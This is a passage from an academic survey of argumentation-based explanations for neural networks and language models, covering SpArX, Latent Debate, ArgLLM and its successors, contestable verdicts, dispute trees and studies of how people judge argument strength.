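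In larger networks the errors also build up from layer to layer. SpArX groups the neurons in each layer by their outputs in the original network. Kim and Lee instead merge one layer and recompute the outputs that follow from it before grouping the next, so that later merges can compensate for earlier ones. They tested this on 569 breast-cancer cases with 30 features each. For a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, input-output unfaithfulness fell from 0.0131 to 0.0104, which is a fall of 21 per cent, though they describe it as a 26 per cent improvement. Structural unfaithfulness fell by only 6 per cent, from 0.4342 to 0.4084. It also peaked twice along the layers, which Kim and Lee attribute to one layer's loss growing in the next.

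They measure how hard a graph is to follow by multiplying together the number of merged neurons in each hidden layer. In a fully connected network, this product is the number of paths from one input to one output. Merging two hidden layers of 100 neurons each into two layers of 10 reduces the number of paths from 10,000 to 100, which is still a lot for a person to trace.

Neither measure tests whether the meaning someone assigns to a merged argument is correct. SpArX can show a word cloud of the input features that affect the argument most. If the word cloud leads a reader to think the argument is about age when it depends on a combination of age and income, both measures stay the same.

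Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)*, represent random forests, in which many decision trees vote, as argument graphs and look for sufficient and necessary reasons for a classification. Testing a claim that certain feature values are sufficient doesn't require comparing internal values, because a single counterexample can refute it. But finding such reasons takes so much computation that they also propose a probabilistic approximation.

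### Whether contributions survive the merging

*On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks* (Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the arguments that mattered most in the original graph still mattered most after merging into a smaller graph. It computed gradient contributions for arguments and Shapley scores for relations in the original graph, averaged them within each merged group, and compared the averages with the scores in the smaller graph. The table gives the percentage of the ten highest-scoring items that stayed in the top ten.

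| Dataset | Arguments, 20% compression | Arguments, 80% | Relations, 20% | Relations, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower species) | 58 | 73 | 28 | 39 |
| Diabetes | 82 | 59 | 25 | 49 |
| Breast cancer | 78 | 60 | 27 | 28 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 88 | 60 | 31 | 62 |

Peacock and colleagues conclude that merging preserves the contributions of arguments well and those of relations poorly. The overall order of the arguments changes little even at 90 per cent compression, where the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is between 0.82 and 0.93. The comparison with relations is less clear, because the relation scores came from sampling and from smaller networks, with 2 to 10 neurons per layer compared with 10 to 100 for the arguments. The rise in the last column is probably due in part to chance, since ten relations make up a larger share of a smaller graph.

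More seriously, both kinds of score ignore the weights on the relations, as Peacock and colleagues acknowledge. Potyka's match between graph and network depends on those weights. In the network with h, setting every weight to 1 or −1 changes the final strength of o from 0.276 to 0.525, enough to reverse a decision with a threshold of 0.5. The scores therefore describe a graph that no longer matched the network even before any merging.

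Peacock and colleagues also searched the small graph for weights that would give the topic argument a desired strength, then transferred those weights to the full network to test whether they worked there. This reached the target in only 2 to 21 per cent of cases, although it brought the strength closer to the target in 80 to nearly 100 per cent. They blame their assumption that each merged weight divides equally among the original relations. Part of the problem is probably that dividing at all makes the weights too small. SpArX averages incoming weights, so the originals should on average be as large as the merged weight.

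### A debate inside a language model

A large language model has too many neurons for a neuron-by-neuron translation to be useful. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) instead builds a small graph from the internal signals a model produces while judging whether a claim is true or false. The paper calls this graph a structured surrogate, a simple model meant to imitate both the answers and the internal organisation of the complex one.

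The arguments are hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. Chen and colleagues use the last five or six tokens of the prompt and every layer except the final one. They apply the step that normally predicts the next word from the final layer to each hidden state, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False". This gives each argument an initial strength from −1 to 1. They multiply this strength by a weight for the token, which comes from a separate language model and measures how much the meaning of the text changes without that token.

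Within each layer, the arguments form a chain from left to right, and the last argument in each layer also connects to the last one in the layer above. A relation is a support if the two arguments have the same sign and an attack if they don't. The final strengths follow from

$$E = \sum_{b} \sigma(b), \qquad \sigma(a) = \tanh(E) + \tau(a)\,\bigl(1 - \tanh|E|\bigr),$$

where $b$ runs over the arguments that point at $a$. For example, an argument with an initial strength of 0.5 and two neighbours at 0.6 and −0.35 ends at 0.62. The sign of the last argument in the top layer is the graph's answer. The labels "attack" and "support" play no part in this calculation, which simply adds up positive and negative numbers.

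Chen and colleagues tested the graph on six datasets of 500 claims each. The table shows the average percentage of claims on which the graph's answer matched the language model's.

| Method | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent debate | 83.6 | 92.4 | 96.6 |
| Latent debate without token weights | 80.1 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
| Average of all arguments | 80.0 | 90.8 | 90.0 |
| Majority vote of all arguments | 80.0 | 92.3 | 87.9 |
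| Last argument in the top layer, alone | 87.0 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

Some of this agreement may be easy to get. With Llama-8B on MuSiQue, a dataset of hard multi-step questions, five methods score exactly 77.0 per cent. That would happen if all five always gave the same answer and the model gave that answer to 77 per cent of the claims. The paper has no constant-answer baseline, so the table can't rule this out.

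### Matching answers without matching reasons

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the claim that the graph imitates how the model reaches its answers. For two of the three models, a single hidden state with no debate matches the model better than the whole graph does. This is not surprising, since that state is one layer away from the model's output and may already contain the answer. The graph includes the same state as its deciding argument, which alone could explain why the graph agrees with the model.

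Chen and colleagues reply that a single state is not a fair comparison because it does not reproduce the model's internal structure. This defence works only if the debate graph does reproduce that structure, and there is reason to doubt that it does. They describe each hidden state in the model as depending on the states of the same and earlier tokens in the layer below. The graph leaves out most of these connections and adds connections between tokens in the same layer, which the model does not have. When they tried a graph that also linked each token to itself in the next layer, average agreement for Llama-8B fell from 84 to 59 per cent. With links from each token to itself in all higher layers and to all later tokens in its own layer, it fell to 48 per cent. They chose the sparse graph because it is simple and matches the answers best. Those are sensible reasons to use it for predicting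 answers, but they are not evidence of how the model reaches them.

The token weights raise agreement by 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but they are another mismatch because they come from a separate model that plays no part in the language model's decision.

The graph helps detect false answers because the model's hidden states contain a real signal, but most of that signal seems to exist before the debate begins. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on features of the graph, and it reached an average AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random false answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. An existing detector that reads the model's last layer directly also averaged 0.82. Used alone, the variance of the initial strengths has an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the variance of the final strengths and 0.58 for the number of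 attacks.

Better agreement can even come with worse detection. Chen and colleagues replaced their method of reading hidden states with an existing one trained to match the model's final layer. On three datasets, average agreement rose from 86.6 to 93.2 per cent, while the AUROC for detecting false answers fell from 0.87 to 0.67. They suggest that the training distorts information in the middle layers. If so, a surrogate can become more faithful to the model's answers by representing the steps that lead to them less accurately.

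Evidence about reasons would have to come from interventions, as the first condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires. A researcher could alter one hidden state in the language model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. Chen and colleagues removed up to twelve lower layers from the graph to see how detection changed, but they did not alter the language model. They acknowledge that their faithfulness results show no significant advantage over simpler methods, such as analysing a single hidden state. They also acknowledge that latent debate is a diagnostic tool, not a definitive account of a model's reasoning.

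## Language models whose arguments are scored by a formula

Latent debate looks for a debate among a language model's hidden states, and may misdescribe what happens there. In another design, the model writes its arguments in plain language, and a gradual semantics is used to compute the verdict from them. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design as ArgLLM, and several groups have since built on it.

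### From a claim to a verdict

ArgLLM decides whether a claim is true in three steps.

1. A language model writes arguments for and against the claim. The prompt asks for one short argument at a time and allows the answer "N/A" if there is no convincing one. At depth 1, the claim has one supporter and one attacker. At depth 2, each of these has a supporter and an attacker of its own, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
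2. The model gives each argument a base score. The prompt asks how confident it is that the argument makes a compelling case for or against the statement above it, taking account of both truth and relevance. The claim gets either a neutral base score of 0.5 or a score from the model.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength. The verdict is "true" if the strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

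In one example, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model scores the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. A neutral base score would have given a final score of 0.575, so the claim's base score must have been about 0.7. The claim was therefore above the threshold before the arguments were applied, and they raised its score by only about 0.04.

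If the claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter of strength $s$ and one attacker of strength $t$, DF-QuAD reduces to

$$\sigma(\text{claim}) = 0.5 + 0.5\,(s - t).$$

The verdict is "true" exactly when the supporter has the higher score. QE and the Euler-based rule would give the same verdict, because they also raise a claim's score only when support exceeds attack. But if the claim starts at 0.9, the attacker's score must exceed the supporter's by about 0.44 for the verdict to be "false".

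### What the graph explains

ArgEval, a system derived from ArgLLM, recommends medical treatments. Dejl and colleagues describe its graphs as an "inherently faithful explanation". Freedman and colleagues make the same claim for ArgLLM and compare its graphs to decision trees, whose rules explain an output because they produced it. They contrast this with chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering but the answer is not guaranteed to follow from the written steps.

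The claim is correct about the third step, where the graph and the formula alone determine the verdict. Removal, gradient and Shapley contributions therefore describe the computation that produced the verdict.

The first two steps remain as opaque as any other output of a language model. Suppose one model scores the two arguments about Kepler by comparing their quality, while another has learned from its training data that the claim is true and gives a high score to whatever supports it. Both could give the supporter 0.85 and the attacker 0.70, which would produce identical graphs. "The claim passed because its supporter was stronger" would be true of both, but it would leave out that the second model scored the supporter higher because it had already learned that the claim was true. The objection to chain-of-thought prompting therefore applies to the scores too. One test would be to replace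 the arguments with irrelevant text and check whether the true side still scores higher.

### How much depends on the claim's own score

The accuracy results for ArgLLM suggest that the model's prior opinion of the claim matters a great deal. Freedman and colleagues tested seven language models on three sets of 500 claims, which covered common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical examination questions. Averaging their 21 results for each method gives these figures:

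| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 66.4 |
| Chain of thought | 68.1 |
| Model's confidence in the claim, without arguments | 65.7 |
| ArgLLM, neutral claim score, depth 1 | 60.4 |
| ArgLLM, neutral claim score, depth 2 | 61.6 |
| ArgLLM, claim scored by the model, depth 1 | 66.0 |
| ArgLLM, claim scored by the model, depth 2 | 65.4 |

When the arguments alone decide the verdict, accuracy is about five or six points lower than with a direct question. Letting the model score the claim as well recovers nearly all of the loss, but the model's confidence in the claim is about as accurate without any arguments. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding arguments at depth 1 left the reported accuracy unchanged on all three datasets. The arguments may have corrected some verdicts and made others wrong, but on average they added almost nothing. Most of the accuracy of the better version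 of ArgLLM therefore comes from the model's score for the claim, which is the one number the graph does not explain.

ArgEval builds a general graph for each treatment before it receives any patient's details, so a score that the model assigns to the treatment cannot reflect the patient's condition. Versions with such a score matched 65.5 per cent of the correct labels on average, compared with 80.7 per cent for versions with a neutral score.

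Qnt-Arg takes the claim's base score from a separate opaque model. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) designed Qnt-Arg to predict the outcomes of debates from their transcripts, and describe it in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*. The six datasets include online debates, cases before the US Supreme Court and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. A language model writes arguments from each speaker's viewpoint, then separately scores the validity of each argument and of its relation. The relation's score becomes its weight. The claim's base score comes from a "decision model", a commercial system that reads the transcript and returns a probability for each possible answer without giving reasons.

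| Version, at depth 2 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete Qnt-Arg | 78.41 |
| Neutral claim score | 74.75 |
| One joint score for each argument and its relation | 76.72 |
| Both changes | 72.37 |
| Decision model alone | 76.99 |

Giving the claim a neutral score lowers Qnt-Arg's accuracy by 3.66 points, to below that of the decision model alone. The complete version is 1.42 points more accurate than the decision model, or 31 more correct answers out of 2,186. All of this gain comes from cases where the decision model gave no answer a probability of at least 0.8. In the other cases, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The reported percentages imply that there were about 1,270 of these high-probability cases, and that the graph raised accuracy by about four points on the rest.

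The claim's starting score can also determine which arguments look decisive. In one example, the claim is that the side in favour of performance-enhancing drugs in sport gained more audience support than its opponents. The decision model gave the claim 0.385, and the graph raised this to 0.526, which is the right verdict. Without two rebuttals, which question whether emotional anecdotes win over undecided voters, the claim would have reached only 0.492 and failed. If it had started at 0.5, it would have passed with the rebuttals (0.615) or without them (0.587). The rebuttals therefore decided the verdict only because the claim started at 0.385, a score nobody can explain.

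### A verdict that an outside judge can override

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses several copies of a language model as experts. Each expert proposes an answer, and the arguments for and against each answer form a tree. The program chooses the answer with the highest final strength. To find the decisive arguments, it deletes the relation between an argument and the one above it, then recomputes the answer's strength. In a tree, this cuts off the argument and everything below it, so the change in strength equals the argument's removal contribution. ARGORA reports the argument with the largest effect overall, the direct attacker or supporter with the largest effect, and the complete chain of reasons with the largest effect. It judges a chain by the argument at its far end.

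Jin and colleagues call the result a "verifiable causal attribution". That is a fair description for the graph's winner, but ARGORA's final answer may differ. The model that coordinates the discussion also acts as a judge, rating the answers from a compressed transcript without access to the graph or its scores. If its ratings favour another answer strongly enough, the program looks for a single relation whose deletion would make that answer win. The program then overrides the original winner if the closer match with the judge outweighs the change that the deletion makes to the strengths in the graph.

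Suppose answer P has a final strength of 0.6 and answer Q has 0.4. Q has a base score of 0.8 and one attacker of strength 0.5. The judge rates Q at 0.8 and P at 0.2. Deleting the attack raises Q's strength to 0.8, so Q becomes the final answer if the penalty for changing strengths is low. The edited graph supports Q, and anyone can check the arithmetic, but the program deleted the attack because the judge preferred Q. Nobody found anything wrong with the attack. Saying that Q won because no argument counted against it would reverse cause and effect. A faithful explanation has to mention the judge, whose reasons are not in the graph. ARGORA does record its overrides in a report.

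The override also improves accuracy only slightly. Under DF-QuAD, it gave a net gain of two correct answers out of 2,454 questions across seven benchmarks, raising the score on two benchmarks, lowering it on one and leaving four unchanged. A system meant to explain its decisions would be better off without the override.

### Scores learned to give the right verdict

Base scores can also come from a trained model. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs of depth 1, fixes the claim's base score at 0.5 and allows three verdicts: "true" from a strength of 2/3 upwards, "false" from 1/3 downwards, and "uncertain" in between. The researchers first train a scoring model to imitate a prompted language model's scores. Then they take claims with known labels, compute each claim's strength with DF-QuAD and compare it with a target of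 1, 0.5 or 0. They use the gradient of the squared error, taken through the DF-QuAD formula, to adjust the scoring model.

This second phase uses no labels for argument quality. If a true claim has one supporter and one attacker, the error shrinks when the supporter's score rises and the attacker's falls, whatever either argument contains. The scoring model also receives the claim as input, so it could learn to predict directly whether the claim is true and score the arguments to match. The verdict would still follow from the graph, but the base scores would reflect the model's prediction about the claim rather than the quality of the arguments.

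Freedman and colleagues tested whether the scores ranked arguments in the expected order of quality, and how much the scores varied between paraphrases of the same argument. They measured accuracy on 750 claims split equally among three labels, and on 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. For AVeriTeC, they averaged accuracy over the three labels.

| Source of the scores | Agreement with expected order | Variance between paraphrases | Accuracy, 750 claims (%) | Accuracy, AVeriTeC (%) |
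|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 0.878 | 0.013 | 58.5 | 40.6 |
| Trained for verdicts on Qwen3-8B's arguments | 0.525 | 0.007 | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| The same, with extra objectives | 0.944 | 0.005 | 59.0 | 47.1 |
| Trained for verdicts on GPT-5's arguments | 0.709 | 0.008 | 67.7 | 46.0 |
| The same, with extra objectives | 0.921 | 0.006 | 58.4 | 46.6 |

The scorer was first trained to imitate prompted scores. Further training for verdicts alone made it worse at ranking arguments than those prompted scores. Adding objectives that reward the right order and similar scores for paraphrases made it better at ranking than the prompted scores, but with GPT-5's arguments it lowered verdict accuracy on the 750 claims by nine points. The scorer with the most accurate verdicts on that dataset was therefore not the best at ranking arguments. There was no such conflict on AVeriTeC.

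When asked directly, without a graph, the same language model scored 63.5 and 45.4 per cent. Training it to answer directly raised these figures to at most 65.9 and 48.5 per cent, each with a different training method. The trained argument scores can thus perform comparably to direct answers.

### How stable the scores are

A variance of 0.013 between paraphrases corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.11. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and its supporter scores 0.1 higher than its attacker on average. If both scores vary independently by this amount and roughly follow a bell curve, rewording the arguments would reverse the verdict about one time in four, even though the formula is deterministic. With the steadiest trained scores, it would reverse the verdict about one time in six.

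Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, found that simply prompting the model for a confidence score gave more accurate verdicts in ArgLLM than considerably more complex ways of measuring its confidence. But the trained scorers show that accurate verdicts can come from scores that rank arguments badly.

Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, object that a language model scores each argument in isolation, so the scores may not be comparable. In ART, a judge model compares every supporting argument for a statement with every attacking argument and picks the more persuasive one. A standard statistical model for rating competitors turns the wins into tournament scores, which ART averages with the original scores. In one example, two arguments with equal original scores end at 0.7 and 0.4, which corrects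 a mistaken "false" verdict. Wadhwa and colleagues give the claim's new strength as 0.8, but their formula yields 0.65. The tournament scores under one statement always sum to 1, so an argument's final score depends partly on how many other arguments the statement has. The average tournament score falls from 0.5 with two arguments to 0.25 with four.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a gradual semantics weighs arguments as a language model would. Four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, ranked the arguments in 19 short debates. Their rankings were compared with those of QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, with all base scores set to 0.5. The average rank correlation was 0.11 with a plain instruction and 0.46 when the prompt included worked examples that spelled out the attacks and supports. In the longest debate tested, which had 39 arguments, the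 best average was 0.33.

Some disagreement was inevitable because the models were given only the text and had to infer the relations between arguments, while QuAD was given the relations but did not account for how good each argument was. Newer models may agree more closely with QuAD. Still, the verdict computed from a model's arguments may differ from the one the model would reach by weighing them itself.

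Real discussions are harder still. *Have You Been Convinced?* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) used language models to extract argument graphs from 500 discussions on ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. It compared four ways of setting initial strengths: the same value for every argument, relevance to the central claim, position in the graph, and a mixture of relevance and position. The best configuration predicted whether the original poster changed their mind with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. This may be partly because the paper's semantics violates stability, giving an argument with an initial strength of 0 and no attackers or supporters a final strength of 0.5.

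### What inspectability costs in accuracy

Freedman and colleagues (2024) conclude that ArgLLM performs about as well as chain of thought. Later tests with other models and tasks are less favourable to it. The table's figures for Llama 3.3 70B are averages over three datasets of claims.

| Task and language model | Direct (%) | Chain of thought (%) | ArgLLM (%) | Newer method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
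| Claims, average of seven models | 66.4 | 68.1 | 66.0 | |
| Medical claims, GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 83 | |
| Claims, Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5 | 80.1 | 68.2 | ART: 74.7 |
| Debate outcomes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.38 | 75.62 | 65.69 (depth 1), 64.64 (depth 2) | Qnt-Arg: 78.41 |

The last row is somewhat unfair to ArgLLM. Han and colleagues gave it a neutral claim score, which was the weaker option in the original tests, and applied it to a task it was not designed for. Qnt-Arg also used the decision model. Without that model or separate relation scores, Qnt-Arg reached 72.37 per cent, still below direct inference but nearly eight points above ArgLLM at the same depth. Most of its advantage over ArgLLM therefore comes from building the arguments around what the speakers said.

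ART's reported gains came from using a larger model as the judge. With four smaller language models writing the arguments and Llama 3.3 70B judging them, ART's average accuracy was 67.6 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent for the smaller models using chain of thought. When each smaller model judged its own arguments, ART's accuracy fell to 59.4 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B reached 79.5 per cent by answering directly, so much of its knowledge went unused when it only judged the arguments.

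ARGORA did better, beating the best of four simpler methods on four of the seven benchmarks, tying on one and losing on two. These results are for three experts based on GPT-4o-mini, before any override. The simpler methods asked the model once or took a vote among three answers, so ARGORA used far more computation.

Retrieving evidence from outside the model doesn't remove the loss of accuracy. ArgRAG, by Zhu and colleagues, treats retrieved passages as arguments, gives each a base score of 0.5 and computes the claim's strength with QE. In Han and colleagues' tests, it was 3 to 16 points less accurate in all six settings than a language model that only read the same passages. The equal base scores probably account for part of this gap, since they give an unreliable website the same weight as a reliable one. Replacing them with scores from a model raised accuracy by 3.5 to 4.5 points on one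 of the three datasets and by 1.5 points or less on the others.

Han and colleagues' alternative, Qlt-Arg, uses Dung's framework to mark which passages remain acceptable given their conflicts with others, then passes all the passages and the marks to a language model. One version was more accurate than plain retrieval in all six settings. It did this by having the language model produce the final answer, so the answer no longer follows from the graph.

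The formula can also use a graph better than a model can. When Han and colleagues gave a language model Qnt-Arg's complete graph, including the scores, and asked it to decide, it was right 75.07 per cent of the time, compared with 78.41 per cent for DF-QuAD. The main weakness in these systems therefore seems to be the arguments and scores given to the formula. Making the decision inspectable reduces accuracy only slightly when the claim's score already reflects a good opaque judgement, but considerably more when the decision depends on the arguments alone.

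### Contesting a verdict by editing the graph

Users can dispute a verdict by changing the base score of a specific argument. In an example from Freedman and colleagues (2024), ArgLLM wrongly rejects a claim because of an attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. A user notices a fallacy in that argument and lowers its score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to "true". Objecting to a chatbot's answer in conversation might also work, but nothing guarantees which way the answer will change.

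Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, no such edit can move the claim's strength in the wrong direction, whether the user changes a base score or adds an argument. Like the earlier results for single paths, this guarantee requires every argument to have only one path to the claim, which is always the case in ArgLLM's trees. The guarantee covers only the direction of the change, so an edit may leave the verdict the same. For example, if a claim has a base score of 0.9 and a supporter of strength 0.6, even an attacker of strength 1 only lowers the claim's strength to 0.54, which is still high enough for the claim to be accepted.

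*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns this into a web application. Users can change an argument's base score with a slider, or add an attacker or supporter with a button. They can also type an objection into a chat, and the application adds it to the graph as an argument in the appropriate place. Users can upload PDF documents for the model to draw on, and choose between DF-QuAD, QE and the Euler-based rule. The graphs have at most two layers below the claim to avoid overloading users. Each argument can have up to four attackers and four supporters.

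Moving an argument's slider to 0 does not always reduce its strength to 0, because under DF-QuAD and QE its supporters can still raise it. The user may then have to adjust the supporters too, or choose the Euler-based rule, under which the argument's strength stays at 0.

These edits affect only one claim, and the model may repeat its mistake on the next. In ArgEval, edits can carry over to later cases. A language model uses four clinical guidelines to build a general graph for each of nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Each argument carries a condition. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical brain area or the patient functions very poorly in daily life. For each patient, the model extracts the relevant facts from a case description, and the program drops every argument whose condition isn't met, then computes the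 strengths of the rest. Changing an argument in a general graph therefore affects every later patient to whom that argument applies.

Dejl and colleagues tried this on one of 360 invented patients, for whom ArgEval had wrongly recommended surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy. For the radiotherapy, they slightly raised the scores of the arguments against it and lowered those of the arguments for it, until the recommendation's strength was just below 0.5. For the surgery, the general graph contained the right arguments against it, but the model had failed to recognise that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, so the program had dropped them. Because those arguments were missing from this patient's graph, no contribution computed on it could have revealed the error. Dejl and colleagues found the error by inspecting the graphs, and corrected it by clarifying the descriptions of two facts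 to extract.

The two corrections raised the share of matching labels across all the patients from 80.1 to 87.8 per cent, about the same as the language model achieved by scoring the treatments directly. This shows that one edit can improve many decisions, though the test was favourable because Dejl and colleagues knew the correct labels for the patient they chose and counted even a strength just below 0.5 as a match for "not recommended". A mistaken edit would also affect other patients, so anyone who changes a shared graph should first test the change on cases with known answers.

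## What people understand of these explanations

The researchers who traced and corrected ArgEval's mistakes had built the system themselves. A doctor or patient would have to understand its explanations before doing the same, and a proof that an explanation is faithful does not guarantee that they will understand it. A complete explanation of an argument's strength is too much to take in unless the graph is very small, and readers of a shorter explanation usually can't tell what it leaves out.

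### What each form keeps and drops

| Form | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked scores | Sign and size of each argument's contribution, by one measure | The routes by which arguments act, and what other measures would give |
| Picture of the graph | All arguments and relations, sometimes with their strengths | How much each argument matters |
| Dispute tree | Enough arguments to settle whether the strength rose or fell | The exact amount, and any argument not needed for the direction |
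| Scripted dialogue | The relations nearest to the question, in everyday words | Usually the base scores and contributions |
| Generated prose | Whatever the language model includes | Any guarantee, unless someone checks the text |

Yin and colleagues (2023) present contributions as a ranking and as a picture in which every argument has an arrow to the topic argument. Blue arrows show positive contributions, red arrows show negative ones, and thicker arrows show larger ones. The picture is easy to read, but its arrows replace the relations in the original graph, so a reader can't see, for example, that an actor affects a film's rating only through the argument about acting.

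An arrow's thickness can also mislead, because it represents a slope. In the graph for the film *The Post*, discussed earlier, the thickest arrow would belong to the criticism of the writing, which has a slope of −0.21 but barely affected the rating. Most people would probably assume the thickest arrow marks the most important reason.

A picture of the graph itself avoids this problem but soon becomes too large, as the fraud-detection graph did. Wang, Ma and colleagues (*GRAPHIONALE*, 2026) showed diagrams of a language model's reasoning to ten people, mostly research scientists and graduate students. Several found the diagrams overwhelming, and one suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five nodes in each. The fraud-detection graph has 48 arguments, more than twice the 20 that this limit would allow.

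### Dispute trees

In research on Dung's frameworks, a dispute tree lays out an argument graph as a debate between a proponent and an opponent of the topic argument. Čyras and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to graphs whose arguments have strengths. The topic argument is the root of their quantitative dispute tree, and every other node attacks or supports the node above it. A node counts as a proponent if its contribution to the topic argument is zero or positive, and as an opponent if it is negative. An argument that attacks or supports two others can appear twice, once under each.

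Each tree corresponds to a part of the graph, on which one can compute the topic argument's strength. If the strength in the full graph is at least the base score, a tree is sufficient when the strength is also at least the base score in that tree and in every larger tree made by adding more of the graph's arguments. If the strength in the full graph is below the base score, it must also be below the base score in all of these trees. Someone who has seen a sufficient tree therefore knows that nothing else in the graph could reverse the direction of the change.

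Čyras and colleagues give an example in which the strength of a topic argument, a, rises from 0.5 to 0.519 under QE. Arguments b and d support a, and c attacks it. Argument e attacks b and supports c, while f attacks c.

| Arguments shown besides a | Strength of a |
|---|---|
| d | 0.649 |
| c, d | 0.481 |
| c, d, f | 0.524 |
| c, d, e, f | 0.5003 |
| b, c, d, e, f | 0.519 |

Showing only d would give the right direction but isn't sufficient, because a reader who then learned of c would conclude that a had lost strength. The tree with c, d and f is the smallest sufficient one. Adding e brings a's strength very close to 0.5 but not below it.

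The guarantee covers only the direction of the change. Deleting e would change a's strength by 0.058 and deleting f would change it by 0.020, yet the smallest sufficient tree includes f and leaves out e. The guarantee also does not determine a decision whose threshold differs from the base score. Čyras and colleagues prove that a sufficient tree always exists, but their proof uses the tree built from everything that can reach the topic argument. Some graphs may have no smaller sufficient tree, and if a graph has many paths, the copies could make the tree larger than the graph.

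The labels also depend on the chosen measure, as Čyras and colleagues point out. In the earlier conflict graph, with e's base score at 0.7, e has a negative removal contribution but a positive slope, so the same tree would show e as an opponent under the first measure and a proponent under the second. A reader who sees only the word "proponent" can't tell that the other measure would reverse the label.

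### A dialogue that ignores the numbers

The review system behind the graph for *The Post* can answer questions in ordinary language. In an example that Yin and colleagues reproduce, a user asks why the film was highly rated. The system replies that the acting was really great, although the writing was a little poor. When the user asks about the acting, the system names Meryl Streep, and when the user asks about her, it quotes a critic.

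Everything in this exchange corresponds to something in the graph, and most people would find it easy to follow. But it leaves out the main reason for the high rating, which is the film's base score of 0.79 before any of these arguments counted. Together, the arguments raised that score by only 0.058. The answer also leaves out the directing, although deleting that argument would change the rating more than deleting the one about writing.

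Yin and colleagues object that explanations built from a graph's structure alone stay the same whatever the base scores are. Their example is a scripted conversation for the rumour thread, but the film shows the same problem. If the reviewers had criticised the writing much more, so that its base score was 0.5 instead of 0.02, such an explanation would not change.

| | Writing at 0.02 | Writing at 0.5 |
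|---|---|---|
| Final rating | 0.848 | 0.628 |
| Removal contribution of acting | 0.051 | 0.194 |
| Removal contribution of writing | −0.004 | −0.224 |

Writing would now have the largest removal contribution, and the arguments as a whole would lower the rating. The relations would be the same, so a script that used only them would still produce the sentence about great acting and slightly poor writing. A designer could fix this by using the contributions to choose which reason comes first and whether to call the writing "a little" or "very" poor. The dialogue would then change with the numbers, though it would still depend on the designer's choice of measure.

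In *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, Rago, Li and Toni (2023) treat explanation as an exchange of arguments that resolves a conflict, going beyond scripted answers.

### Do people judge strength as the rules do?

These explanations would be easier to understand if people already judged the strength of arguments roughly the way a gradual semantics computes it. The experiments on whether people do this mostly concern graphs without base scores, so they test the rules for QBAFs only indirectly.

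In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), Polberg and Hunter asked participants to judge dialogues, including how much they agreed with the statements in them. They concluded that a model of human argument needs to represent support and probabilities as well as attack. This favours QBAFs over Dung's original framework, at least in that QBAFs include supports and degrees.

*Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) tested whether 98 master's students in Belgrade complied with particular principles. After a short tutorial and three control questions, the students rated the strength of two to four arguments in each of 16 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 4. A randomly chosen group of 57 saw the text with a graph of the attacks, and the other 41 saw only the text.

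The anonymity principle requires the ranking of arguments to depend only on the graph, not on their content. Vesic and colleagues tested it with five pairs of tasks that had the same graph but different contents. In one pair, one task had two historians contradicting each other and a layman about a painter's marriages, and the other had two detectives contradicting each other and a suspect's son about a murder. Averaged over the five pairs, 25 per cent of the text-only group ranked the arguments consistently, compared with 64 per cent of the graph group. In the pair with the largest gap, the figures were 7 and 65 per cent.

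The graph clearly affected the students' ratings, but it is less clear that it improved their judgement. Someone who trusts one detective more than the other has a reason to rate them differently, and a QBAF would represent that reason in the base scores. The students who saw the graph may simply have paid less attention to the content.

A much larger study found no such benefit. In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,048 people online, about 86 per cent of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each participant rated three arguments, A, B and C, from 1 to 5, where C attacks B and B attacks A. In the neutral version, A is the claim that it won't rain today, B is the objection that there are clouds, and C is the reply that clouds of that type do not produce rain. The other version, about natural and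 laboratory-made water, was meant to provoke a bias towards natural things. Some participants also saw the arguments drawn as a graph.

The study tested two principles. Simple reinstatement requires A, which C defends, to be rated higher than B but no higher than C. Void precedence requires an argument that nothing attacks, here C, to be rated higher than any argument that is attacked.

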